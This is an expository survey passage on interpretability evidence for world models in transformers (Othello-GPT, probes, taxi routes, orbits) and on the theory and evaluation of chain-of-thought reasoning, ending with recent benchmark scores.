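There is less evidence from natural text, where no variable has been planted. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search inside a pretrained language model for shapes that could represent belief states. Only one candidate passed both a prediction test and an intervention test. The paper warns that features covering different parts of a single variable can form the same shape without representing a belief state.

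### Othello-GPT

In board games, researchers know the hidden state exactly. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A transcript lists only the squares where players put their discs, but the legal moves depend on the colours of the discs across the whole board.

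Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A network trained without games that began with one particular move had an error rate of 0.02% on games it had not seen, so memorised transcripts cannot explain the result.

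Li and colleagues used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property, such as the colour of the disc on a given square, from the network's activations, while the network itself stays fixed. If the probe succeeds on new games, the activations contain information about that property. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, was wrong for at least 20% of squares. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong for 1.7%.

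A probe's success is weaker evidence about the network when the probe can do more computation, because the activations might contain little more than the list of moves, with the probe calculating the board from it. A comparison with an untrained network, on which the nonlinear probe was wrong about 26% of the time, helps to check for this.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a linear probe can predict with 99.6% accuracy whether an Othello disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, compared with 75.0% for predicting whether it is black or white. This may be because colour depends on the product of two numbers, which a linear probe can read separately but can't multiply. Let $s$ be $+1$ for the current player's disc and $-1$ for the opponent's, and let $p$ be $+1$ on Black's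 turns and $-1$ on White's. The disc is black when $s \times p = 1$.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, since the rest of the network may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations to represent one disc as the other colour. They then took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, and compared the two sets. There were 2.72 errors on average without the edit and 0.10 with it.

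Li and colleagues had done a similar experiment with the nonlinear probe. The model's predictions followed the edited board even when no sequence of legal moves could have produced it. Memorised regularities in transcripts would hardly explain this, since no transcript leads to such a board.

The interventions show that the network uses its representation of the board, but not how it computes that representation or whether it always needs it. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe also works on a single-layer Othello-GPT. A game can last 60 moves, and earlier captures affect later ones, so one layer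 can hardly replay the game move by move. It presumably estimates the state of each square from patterns in the list of moves.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven types of language model, including Mistral and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned very similar board features. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model. Their results show that the original finding was not peculiar to one network, but they do not explain how the networks compute the board.

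### Maps and dates in language models

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fed the names of places, historical figures and works of art into Meta's Llama 2 models, and trained linear probes on the models' activations to predict coordinates and dates. The probes also worked for names they had not been trained on.

A map recovered in this way may not require much knowledge of geography. Writers tend to mention neighbouring towns together and to use the same regional words for both. A network that gives similar representations to names that appear in similar text will therefore place neighbours close together, and a linear probe can turn this arrangement into latitude and longitude. Showing that the model uses coordinates would require an intervention, such as changing a town's coordinates in the activations and checking whether the model's driving directions to that town change.

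### Taxi routes and an incoherent street map

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported a test for internal world models that needs no access to activations. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models nearly always predicted a legal next turn. However, they often failed to represent the overall street network, which led to invalid routes and made them fragile under small changes, as Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) recount in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*.

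The test uses the fact that the current state is all that matters for the future. Suppose two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and are heading for the same destination. Any legal way to continue from one history must then be legal from the other. In symbols, histories $h_1$ and $h_2$ lead to the same state only if

$$h_1c \text{ is valid} \iff h_2c \text{ is valid} \qquad \text{for every continuation } c.$$

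If two histories leave a taxi at the same corner, a coherent model should accept the same continuations after both. If they leave it at different corners, the model should accept some continuation after one history that it rejects after the other. Vafa's team found that the models often failed these tests. When the team reconstructed a street map from the models' routes, it contained many streets that do not exist.

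A model can have high next-turn accuracy despite such errors because most corners in a grid allow the same few turns. A driver with only a vague idea of their location could suggest legal turns most of the time, but would make mistakes when planning a long detour.

Zhong and colleagues offer one explanation. In a simplified mathematical model of training, next-token prediction makes the representations of two histories more similar mainly when the same token comes next in both. To test this, they trained transformers to find routes through graphs of 100 points. The models were about 97% accurate, but on random graphs, their activations for two histories with the same goal and the same next position had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29. A score of 1 means the activations point in the same direction, and unrelated histories scored 0.01.

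Training a model to predict four tokens ahead raised the similarity to 0.44, but predicting further ahead could create false connections. A small linear model trained on the routes A–C–E and B–D–E to predict two steps ahead strengthened a link from A to D that was absent from the data. The low similarity scores are weaker evidence of incoherence than the taxi test, because a network could store the current position in a few dimensions and use the others for the route so far, much as the fractal of belief states took up only two of 64 dimensions.

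Transformers can learn coherent world models in some settings. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, trained transformers on sequences of actions from five standard planning domains. The transformers were given only the actions' names, not their preconditions or effects. Ordinary planning software could use explicit rules extracted from the trained networks to reach goals from starting points that were absent from training. Standard attention failed on longer sequences, although rules extracted from a transformer trained on shorter ones still worked. But the training data also included sequences labelled as impossible, and a collection of real journeys has no such labels.

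### Orbits without Newton's law

In 2025 Vafa and another group of colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted future positions very accurately. By Newton's law, the gravitational force between bodies of mass $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$ is

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

The researchers fine-tuned the model on a small number of examples to predict these forces, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The resulting formulas were not Newton's and changed with the sample of solar systems. The researchers concluded that the model had learned rules of thumb for predicting orbits instead of the underlying mechanics.

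They ran a similar test on Othello, where fine-tuned networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. This fits the training task, which rewards predicting legal moves. It is also compatible with the probing results, because a network can represent the whole board while fine-tuning relies mainly on the features most useful for the next move.

### Facts that the training data imply

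Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested whether networks fill in unseen facts that follow from the facts in training. They built artificial worlds with 1,024 states and a few actions that lead from one state to another. In one kind of world, "right" always undoes "left", so if left leads from state 7 to state 412, right must lead from 412 to 7. Other worlds had rules such as two actions giving the same result in either order (commutativity), or two actions in a row giving the same result as a third (composition).

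The researchers trained networks on 95% of the transitions and tested them on the other 5%, which followed from the training transitions and the rule. In their main experiments, each training path had two actions. With next-state training, the network saw the state reached after the first action before it predicted the result of the second. Compositional training used the same paths but left this middle state out of the input, so the network had to combine the two actions.

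| Test on unseen facts | Middle state shown | Middle state hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial worlds: inverse, order and composition rules | chance | 96% |
| Artificial worlds: an action repeated three to five times returns to the start | chance | chance |
| Virtual rooms: one move undoes another | 50% | 83% |
| Virtual rooms: order of moves does not matter | 51% | 93% |
| Language models: predecessor and successor | about 1% | 45% |
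| Language models: parent's parent is grandparent | about 1% | 73% |

In the virtual rooms, the networks predicted images, and shifting the pixels of the last image was enough to be right 41% to 44% of the time. In the artificial worlds, networks trained to predict the next state stayed at chance even when they were larger, had more states or trained for longer, though the largest had only 10 million parameters. With both kinds of training, the networks fitted the facts in the training set perfectly.

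After next-state training, 64% of the networks' wrong answers were the state that a different action would have led to from the same starting point. The training data contradicted this shortcut at almost every state. When the middle state was hidden, 36% of wrong answers were of this kind.

Some unseen facts follow only from other unseen facts. Detkov and Thomson counted how many rounds of inference each fact needed. After compositional training on two-action paths, accuracy was 95% on facts that needed one round, 49% on those that needed two, 15% for three and 5% for four. Training on four-action paths raised accuracy on two-round facts to 95%. The networks learned facts that needed fewer rounds first, and they rarely got a fact right before the facts it depended on.

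In the language-model tests, the researchers fine-tuned models with up to 4 billion parameters on family facts about renamed people. One version of the text read "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and the other read "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". The models learned both versions by next-token prediction, so that objective alone does not explain the failure, and how much the text spelled out also mattered.

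The 73% for grandparents is generous, because "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" nearly states the fact being tested. In an artificial world, removing such hints reduced accuracy from 92% to 50%. Neither version helped the models infer children from parents, a failure that resembles the reversal curse. Artificial family trees suggest a cause, since accuracy was 99% when each parent had one child but fell to 63% when one parent in ten had a second.

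Othello transcripts omit the board state, just as compositional training omits the intermediate state. This may help explain why Othello-GPT learned to track the board. But taxi directions also omit the intersection each turn leads to, and a model trained on them did not learn a coherent street map, so omitting the state does not guarantee a coherent internal model.

### Partial models, local rules and demanding tests

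A partial model of the world may be enough to predict the training data. A planet's past positions largely determine its ellipse, and a predictor that has learned to continue ellipses doesn't need to calculate forces. Similarly, a model trained on shortest routes gains nothing from learning about streets those routes avoid. Vafa's 2024 results support this view, because models trained on random walks through Manhattan recovered a more coherent map than those trained on shortest routes.

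Local rules explain errors such as answering with the result of the wrong action better than a world model does. The one-layer Othello network also seems to use a collection of rules about particular squares. But local rules can amount to a world model if they cover every case and agree with one another, because together they then give the right state everywhere. The network that learned modular addition used a single compact algorithm for all inputs, whereas Othello-GPT seems to use several methods. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has separate circuits for the endgame.

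Some of the tests also require more than accurate prediction. The orbit model's pretraining loss did not measure force predictions, and the artificial worlds' training data excluded the held-out transitions. A network could therefore reach the lowest possible loss and still fail these tests. This defence is weaker for the taxi models. If the rest of a route depends only on the current corner and the destination, the best predictor gives the same continuations for any two histories that share both. A model that treats such histories differently has some excess loss, though it may be too small to notice when averaged over turns.

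Statistical learning theory can express many of these differences. Invalid routes are errors, so researchers can measure their risk by scoring whole routes instead of single turns. Detours come from a different distribution, where risk is equally well defined but a bound for ordinary journeys does not apply. In the artificial worlds, the training data alone do not determine the unseen transitions. Inductive bias determined them, and hiding the middle state changed that bias.

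The theory can't distinguish two networks that compute the same function. If one tracks the Othello board and the other applies a long list of rules with identical results, both have the same loss on every dataset. Researchers can tell them apart only by examining their activations or by fine-tuning both and comparing the results. If a network plays an illegal move, a probe can also show whether its representation of the board was wrong or a later layer misused a correct one, while the loss is the same in both cases.

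## Reasoning in many steps

Othello-GPT never writes the board down, so it has to work out the state of the squares internally before it predicts a move. A chatbot can also write an intermediate result as text and read it back as input for the next step. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. A chain lets a model carry out computations that don't fit into one pass, and changes how much data it needs to learn a task.

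### What one pass cannot compute

A transformer with 50 layers performs 50 rounds of attention and feedforward processing before it outputs a token, whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand. As He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task*, a longer prompt adds parallel computation without adding sequential steps.

Complexity theorists describe computations of this shape with a class of circuits called TC⁰. These circuits have a fixed depth, and their size grows only polynomially with the input. Their gates can take any number of inputs and include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one pass of a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ if its numerical precision grows only as the logarithm of the prompt's length. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*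 (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues proved that constant precision tightens this limit to circuits without majority gates. The universal approximation theorems don't contradict these limits, because they let the network grow with the problem.

TC⁰ is still a large class. It contains multiplication, sorting and the parity of a string, which depends only on the number of ones, not their order. The order of the steps does matter when a model has to work out the final arrangement of five cups from a list of shuffles.

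| Instruction | Order of the cups afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Swap the first two | B A C D E |
| Move the last cup to the front | E B A C D |
| Swap the first two | B E A C D |
| Move the last cup to the front | D B E A C |

Starting with the move instead, and alternating as before, gives A D E B C. With four cups or fewer, the shuffles form a solvable group, which breaks down into parts where order doesn't matter. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) notes that transformers of fixed depth can compose shuffles of this kind. The shuffles of five cups don't break down this way. David Barrington showed in 1986 that composing them is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, though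 nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can track five cups through lists of every length in one pass.

The limit applies to arbitrarily long lists, but real prompts are finite. Combining shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes ten rounds for 1,024 shuffles and twenty for a million. A model with dozens of layers might therefore have enough depth for any list that fits in its prompt. Other problems don't seem to allow this shortcut. For example, no known method for evaluating a circuit in which every gate depends on the one before does much better than working through the gates in order.

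*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a limit that doesn't rest on any conjecture. A model with $L$ layers, $H$ attention heads, $d$ numbers per token and $p$ bits of precision can't compose a certain sequence of functions over $n$ tokens if

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}.$$

With 32 heads, 128 numbers and 16 bits, the left side is 65,536. Even for a single layer, the theorem then applies only to prompts longer than about $10^{77}$ tokens, so it has no practical consequences for existing models.

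### What a written chain adds

In the table of cups, each row follows from the previous one by one easy step. A model that writes out the rows needs only enough depth for one step, because it reads its own last row as input. The same idea works for any circuit. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer of constant depth can simulate a circuit of $T$ gates in $T$ written steps. It can write one gate's value at each step, using attention to look up the values of the gate's inputs.

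*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) collects results on how the length of the chain of thought affects what a transformer can compute. The results assume slightly different idealised forms of attention.

| Length of the chain, for a prompt of $n$ tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Still only what constant-depth circuits can |
| Proportional to $n$ | Every linear-time function, but nothing that needs more than about $n^2$ time |
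| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that any program can compute |

These theorems show that suitable parameters exist. He and colleagues instead study what an already trained model can do when its chain is replaced by something unrelated to the chain's content, such as filler tokens. This limits the model again to a constant number of passes. Its accuracy can't exceed what they call the ceiling of the task, the best average accuracy any constant-depth circuit can reach. For composing the 60 even permutations of five objects, a known theorem shows that the ceiling is the guessing rate, 1 in 60. Small transformers that wrote chains solved lists of 8 to 128 permutations perfectly, but their accuracy fell to this rate when the researchers erased the chain.

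The ceilings of ordinary mathematics tests are unknown. On two of them, MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences didn't lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. The models clearly relied on what they had written. But the theorem holds in only one direction, so low accuracy without the chain doesn't prove that the task has a low ceiling. Another model might have learned to answer the same questions directly.

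### Learning from chains and from answers alone

A chain can also compensate for a very simple model. No linear rule computes whether exactly one of two bits $x$ and $y$ is 1, but a linear next-token predictor can compute this in two tokens. It first writes $z = 1$ if $x + y > 1.5$ and $z = 0$ otherwise, and then answers 1 if $x + y - 2z > 0.5$. This works because choosing a token applies a nonlinear threshold, as a hidden layer would.

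In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) proves that for every function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a dataset of chains of intermediate steps from which a linear next-token predictor learns to approximate it. To create this dataset, someone must already know how to compute the function and must write out the steps. Malach also trained a network without attention to multiply four-digit numbers from worked examples, and it did about as well as a transformer with nine times as many parameters.

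Malach's proof treats each step of the chain as a separate function to learn, so longer chains require more examples. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, instead use the fact that a language model applies the same parameters at every step. Suppose a generator from a class $\mathcal F$ runs for $T$ steps, and its last token is the answer. Each generator produces exactly one chain for a given prompt, so running for longer can't increase the number of functions the learner has to choose between. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a generator that gives the right answer on all of

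$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln|\mathcal F| + \ln\frac1\delta\Big)$$

training prompts will be wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new ones. For a model with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each, 99% accuracy and 99% confidence take 2.2 million examples, whether the chain has ten steps or ten million. With 10 billion parameters, the same formula asks for about 22 trillion examples, so it hardly explains how developers get good results from far fewer.

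This guarantee holds even if the learner sees only the final answers, but finding a generator that fits them can be computationally infeasible. If the training data also include the intermediate steps, the learner can check each one separately.

For infinite classes, chains also reduce the number of examples needed. If the class has VC dimension $d$, learning from answers alone can take on the order of $dT$ examples. Joshi and colleagues show that about $d \log T$ are enough with full chains. Their bound depends on the logarithm of the number of ways the class can label the prefixes in the chains. There are $mT$ prefixes in $m$ chains, and the number of labellings grows only as the $d$-th power of $mT$, so its logarithm grows only as $d \log(mT)$.

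Later, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, showed that the number of chains needed doesn't have to grow with $T$ at all, though their bound has an extra factor that can be exponential in $d$. With answers alone, they showed, the number of examples needed can grow with $T$ at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies the strictest version, in which one wrong token makes the whole chain wrong. According to Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, this line of work has established that learning to generate a long chain takes no more examples than learning to predict a single token. But the method behind that result is computationally intractable.

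As a practical alternative for small vocabularies, Altabaa and colleagues propose training several generators on random resamples of the data and picking each token by majority vote. At a typical step, most of the generators are right, even if different ones are wrong at different steps. With 99% confidence, 18 generators are enough for chains of 1,000 tokens and 28 for chains of a million.

All four results assume that some generator in the class reproduces every training chain exactly, and that each prompt has one correct chain. Worked solutions on the web don't meet these assumptions, since people solve the same problem in different ways and make mistakes. The results also assume that new prompts come from the same source as the training prompts.

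### Whether errors compound

According to a well-known argument, long chains of reasoning are bound to fail. If each step is right with probability 0.99, errors are independent and none are repaired, then a chain of 100 steps is right with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
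| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Early models behaved roughly this way. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites 2021 tests of OpenAI's Codex in which the success rate fell by a factor of two to three with each added operation. The table also shows why modest improvements matter so much, since cutting the error rate tenfold allows chains ten times as long.

The sample complexity results are compatible with this arithmetic. A generator that gets 99% of 100-step chains right must have an error rate of about 0.01% per step. According to the theorems, reaching this rate doesn't take more chains as the chains get longer, partly because longer chains also contain more steps to learn from.

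The assumption that no error is repaired is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose a check catches 90% of wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and the model retries after each rejection. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If the check catches only 10% of wrong steps, the success rate rises to only 40%. A model that checks its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error, so outside checks, such as running a program, are more reliable. If a perfect check of the final answer is available, ten independent attempts, each with a 37% chance of success, give a 99% chance that at least one passes.

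Errors also differ in how much damage they do. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, treat a chain as a series of questions that a model $f$ answers in turn, where $g$ gives the correct answers. Let $Q_f$ be the last question when the model answers all the earlier ones, and $Q_g$ the last question when they are answered correctly. With $\ell$ as the loss,

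$$\text{reasoning risk} \;\le\; \underbrace{\mathbb E\,\ell\big(f(Q_f),\,f(Q_g)\big)}_{\text{cost of going off course}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E\,\ell\big(f(Q_g),\,g(Q_g)\big)}_{\text{error on the last question}}.$$

Their example is $7 \times 26$, which becomes $7 \times 2 = 14$, $10 \times 14 = 140$, $7 \times 6 = 42$ and $140 + 42 = 182$. The chain lets a model that has learned only single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition solve a kind of problem it has never seen, which keeps the second term small. But if the model answers 15 at the first step and does everything else correctly, it ends with $150 + 42 = 192$. The second term is then zero, and the first term contains the whole error, which the multiplication by ten has increased from 1 to 10.

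Zhang and colleagues prove that the first term can stay bounded, grow linearly or grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, suppose each step multiplies the existing error by $a$ and adds 0.01. If $a = 0.5$, the error never exceeds 0.02. After 100 steps, it reaches 1 if $a = 1$ and about 1,400 if $a = 1.1$. Without limits on how strongly small differences affect later steps, the first term can be arbitrarily large even for a model that is always close to the truth. The calculation $0.99^{100}$ applies only to tasks where any error makes the answer wrong.

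### A failure that begins in training

Pretraining uses teacher forcing, so the prefix at every position comes from the real text, not from the model's own output. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that this can stop a model from learning the right rule.

One test uses a star-shaped graph, in which several paths lead outwards from a centre. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names the centre and one endpoint, and the model has to write the path between them. The first step is difficult because choosing it requires working backwards from the endpoint. After that, each node has only one way onwards. During training, the correct first step is already in the prefix for all later predictions, so the model can get them right by looking up which node comes next. It learns this shortcut quickly and then receives almost no useful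 signal about how to choose the path.

With five paths, such a model picks the right one 20% of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan's transformers failed this way on new graphs from the training distribution, so neither compounding errors nor unfamiliar inputs explain the result. Reversing the path in the training text solved the problem, because every step from the endpoint back to the centre is easy.

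A model with the lowest possible next-token loss would choose the right first step, so the objective is not at fault. Gradient descent fails to find a rule that the data determine, as it does with sparse parity. Checking each step against the list of connections wouldn't help, because every step along the wrong path is a valid connection. The model would have to check whether the path ends in the right place and, if it doesn't, go back to the start.

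### Reasoning outside the training distribution

If a chain of thought breaks a new problem into familiar steps, a model should be able to combine those steps in new ways. Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training small transformers from scratch to transform strings of letters step by step. The models were nearly perfect on the kinds of problem they had trained on. They almost always failed on new combinations of transformations and on strings of a different length, often after writing plausible-looking steps. A little extra training on the new cases restored their accuracy. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as widening the range of problems familiar to the models rather than as a sign of general reasoning.

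Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, found more success with a different kind of novelty. They taught 12-layer transformers individual facts about 1,000 invented entities, but gave them problems combining facts about only 900. They then tested the models on problems about the other 100.

| Task | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|
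| Pick the largest of three values | 91% | 96% |
| Sort three entities | 18% | 92% |
| Sort four entities | 4% | 83% |
| Follow two relations in a row | 0% | 100% |
| Find the entity that meets two conditions | 0% | 1% |

In the last task, the models' written steps were right 93% of the time, yet the answers were almost always wrong. Early in training, models also gave right answers when the written steps were missing or contradicted the answer. A written chain is therefore not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer.

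A mathematical account of new combinations comes from Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. In one of their examples, a model has learned to translate from English to French and from French to German, and has to translate from English to German. When a model's top choice for a token is wrong, the right token has a probability of at most one half, which means a loss of at least $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats. If each step is one token and the average loss per step is 0.001 nats, at most 0.14% of steps can be wrong, and at most 14% of 100-step chains can contain an error. In general, for steps of $k$ tokens and a loss that never exceeds $B$,

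$$\text{risk on the new task} \;\le\; \frac{Bk}{\ln 2}\,\sum_{i=1}^{T} \text{risk on step } i.$$

The combination need not appear in training, but each step must look as it did in training. If it doesn't, the bound gains a term that measures the mismatch. This suggests one explanation for the failures that Zhao and colleagues found. In their setup, the prompt that names an unfamiliar combination remains in the prefix at every step, so even a familiar transformation appears in a new context. Liang and colleagues found in their experiments that models generalised much better when the chain explicitly tracked the current state.

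Longer problems are also harder because the model has to find the relevant step in more text. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) analysed a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent to follow a changing state. They proved that how far it generalises depends on the algebra of the task. Turning a dial with six positions is easy because exactly one turn leads from any position to any other, so a model trained on short lists of turns can handle much longer ones. Following one cup through shuffles of five cups is harder because many shuffles have the same effect on that cup. For example, 24 of the 120 possible shuffles move a cup from the second position to the fourth. These similar shuffles spread the model's attention over irrelevant parts of the prompt, and it generalises only to lists a constant factor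 longer than those in training.

Huang and colleagues also prove that a model can extend this range by training on its own chains. At each stage, it learns from its own solutions to problems of one length and can then solve problems twice as long, so seven stages take it from 8 steps to 1,024. The proof covers a task where the model's solutions at each new length are reliable enough to train on, which is not assured for most real tasks.

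To investigate where models trained on ordinary text learn their reasoning steps, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents influenced the answers of two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line, they usually didn't contain the answer but tended to demonstrate a method, in a formula or a piece of code. The same documents also influenced the answers to many questions of the same type. This is evidence that the models closely followed methods people had written down, rather than looking up stored answers. However, the influence scores are approximations, and the problems took only a few steps.

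### Learning from rewards

Developers now train reasoning models further with reinforcement learning. The model writes a chain and an answer, a program or another model scores the result, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The objective is the expected reward

$$\mathbb E_{x}\;\mathbb E_{y \sim q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is what the model itself wrote. If 30% of web pages give a certain wrong answer to a question, a model with the lowest possible pretraining loss gives it 30% of the time. A model with the highest reward never gives it, however common it is in text.

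The ideas of statistical learning theory still apply to the prompts. A developer can compare the average reward on training prompts with the average reward on new prompts from the same source, and the difference is a generalisation gap. But the outputs no longer come from a fixed distribution, because they change with the model. The KL divergence from human text also no longer measures error.

Many developers do keep a penalty $\beta$ on the KL divergence from the original model $q_0$. The best output distribution is then proportional to

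$$q_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With a reward of 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong ones and $\beta = 0.2$, a model that was right 10% of the time becomes right 94% of the time. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. In practice, training doesn't raise a probability of one in a billion either, because the model never writes that answer during training and so never receives the reward.

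Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) report in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that easier problems can provide a way around this. Their prompts describe two separate chains of points, joined by arrows, and name a starting point. The model has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It can visit other points first, but it is rewarded only for the right final answer. Under the same conjecture as for the cups, no transformer of fixed depth can do this in one step for chains of every length.

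A simple one-layer transformer provably learns to follow a chain of arrows one by one if enough training problems start near the end of the chain. It can then solve longer problems than those in training. Without these simple examples, its behaviour hardly changes even after exponentially long training. When the model wanders at random from a distant start, it is hard to tell which of its steps were useful, whereas from a point next to the end, a single step forward earns the reward. The theorem concerns a simplified network that never repeats a point, but experiments with Qwen models on mathematics problems gave results consistent with it.

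The reward doesn't determine this method uniquely. Ran-Milo and colleagues constructed another transformer that mostly steps backwards and occasionally forwards. It can be made to take arbitrarily many steps to reach the right end, yet it earns nearly the same reward. As with pretraining loss, the objective leaves some behaviour non-identifiable, and the bias of gradient training determines which of the two methods the model learns.

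### Current scores

The failures of small models are a poor guide to what the largest systems can do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. When it came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, using the standard software on which it bases comparisons between models. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, have risen even further from a best of about 5% in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and later solved the one that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, then declared it saturated.

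Contamination could account for part of such scores. In February 2026, an OpenAI audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test. FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, but Epoch AI disclosed in 2025 that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. The ARC games used for the official score are not public, although developers can train on similar ones.

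Contamination is a less plausible explanation when a model produces new mathematics. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of which include proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors, and mathematicians have had little time to examine them.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that language models fail whenever a task is unfamiliar, but they don't show how the models succeed. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and, on the same day, 99.9% with different software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The score therefore depends on how the software feeds the model's earlier output back to it, as well as on the model's parameters. FrontierMath mostly grades final answers, so a lucky guess from a flawed derivation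 gets the same mark as a sound derivation. A computer-checked proof rules out flawed steps, but it doesn't show whether the model adapted a known argument, combined familiar steps or found the proof after thousands of failed attempts.
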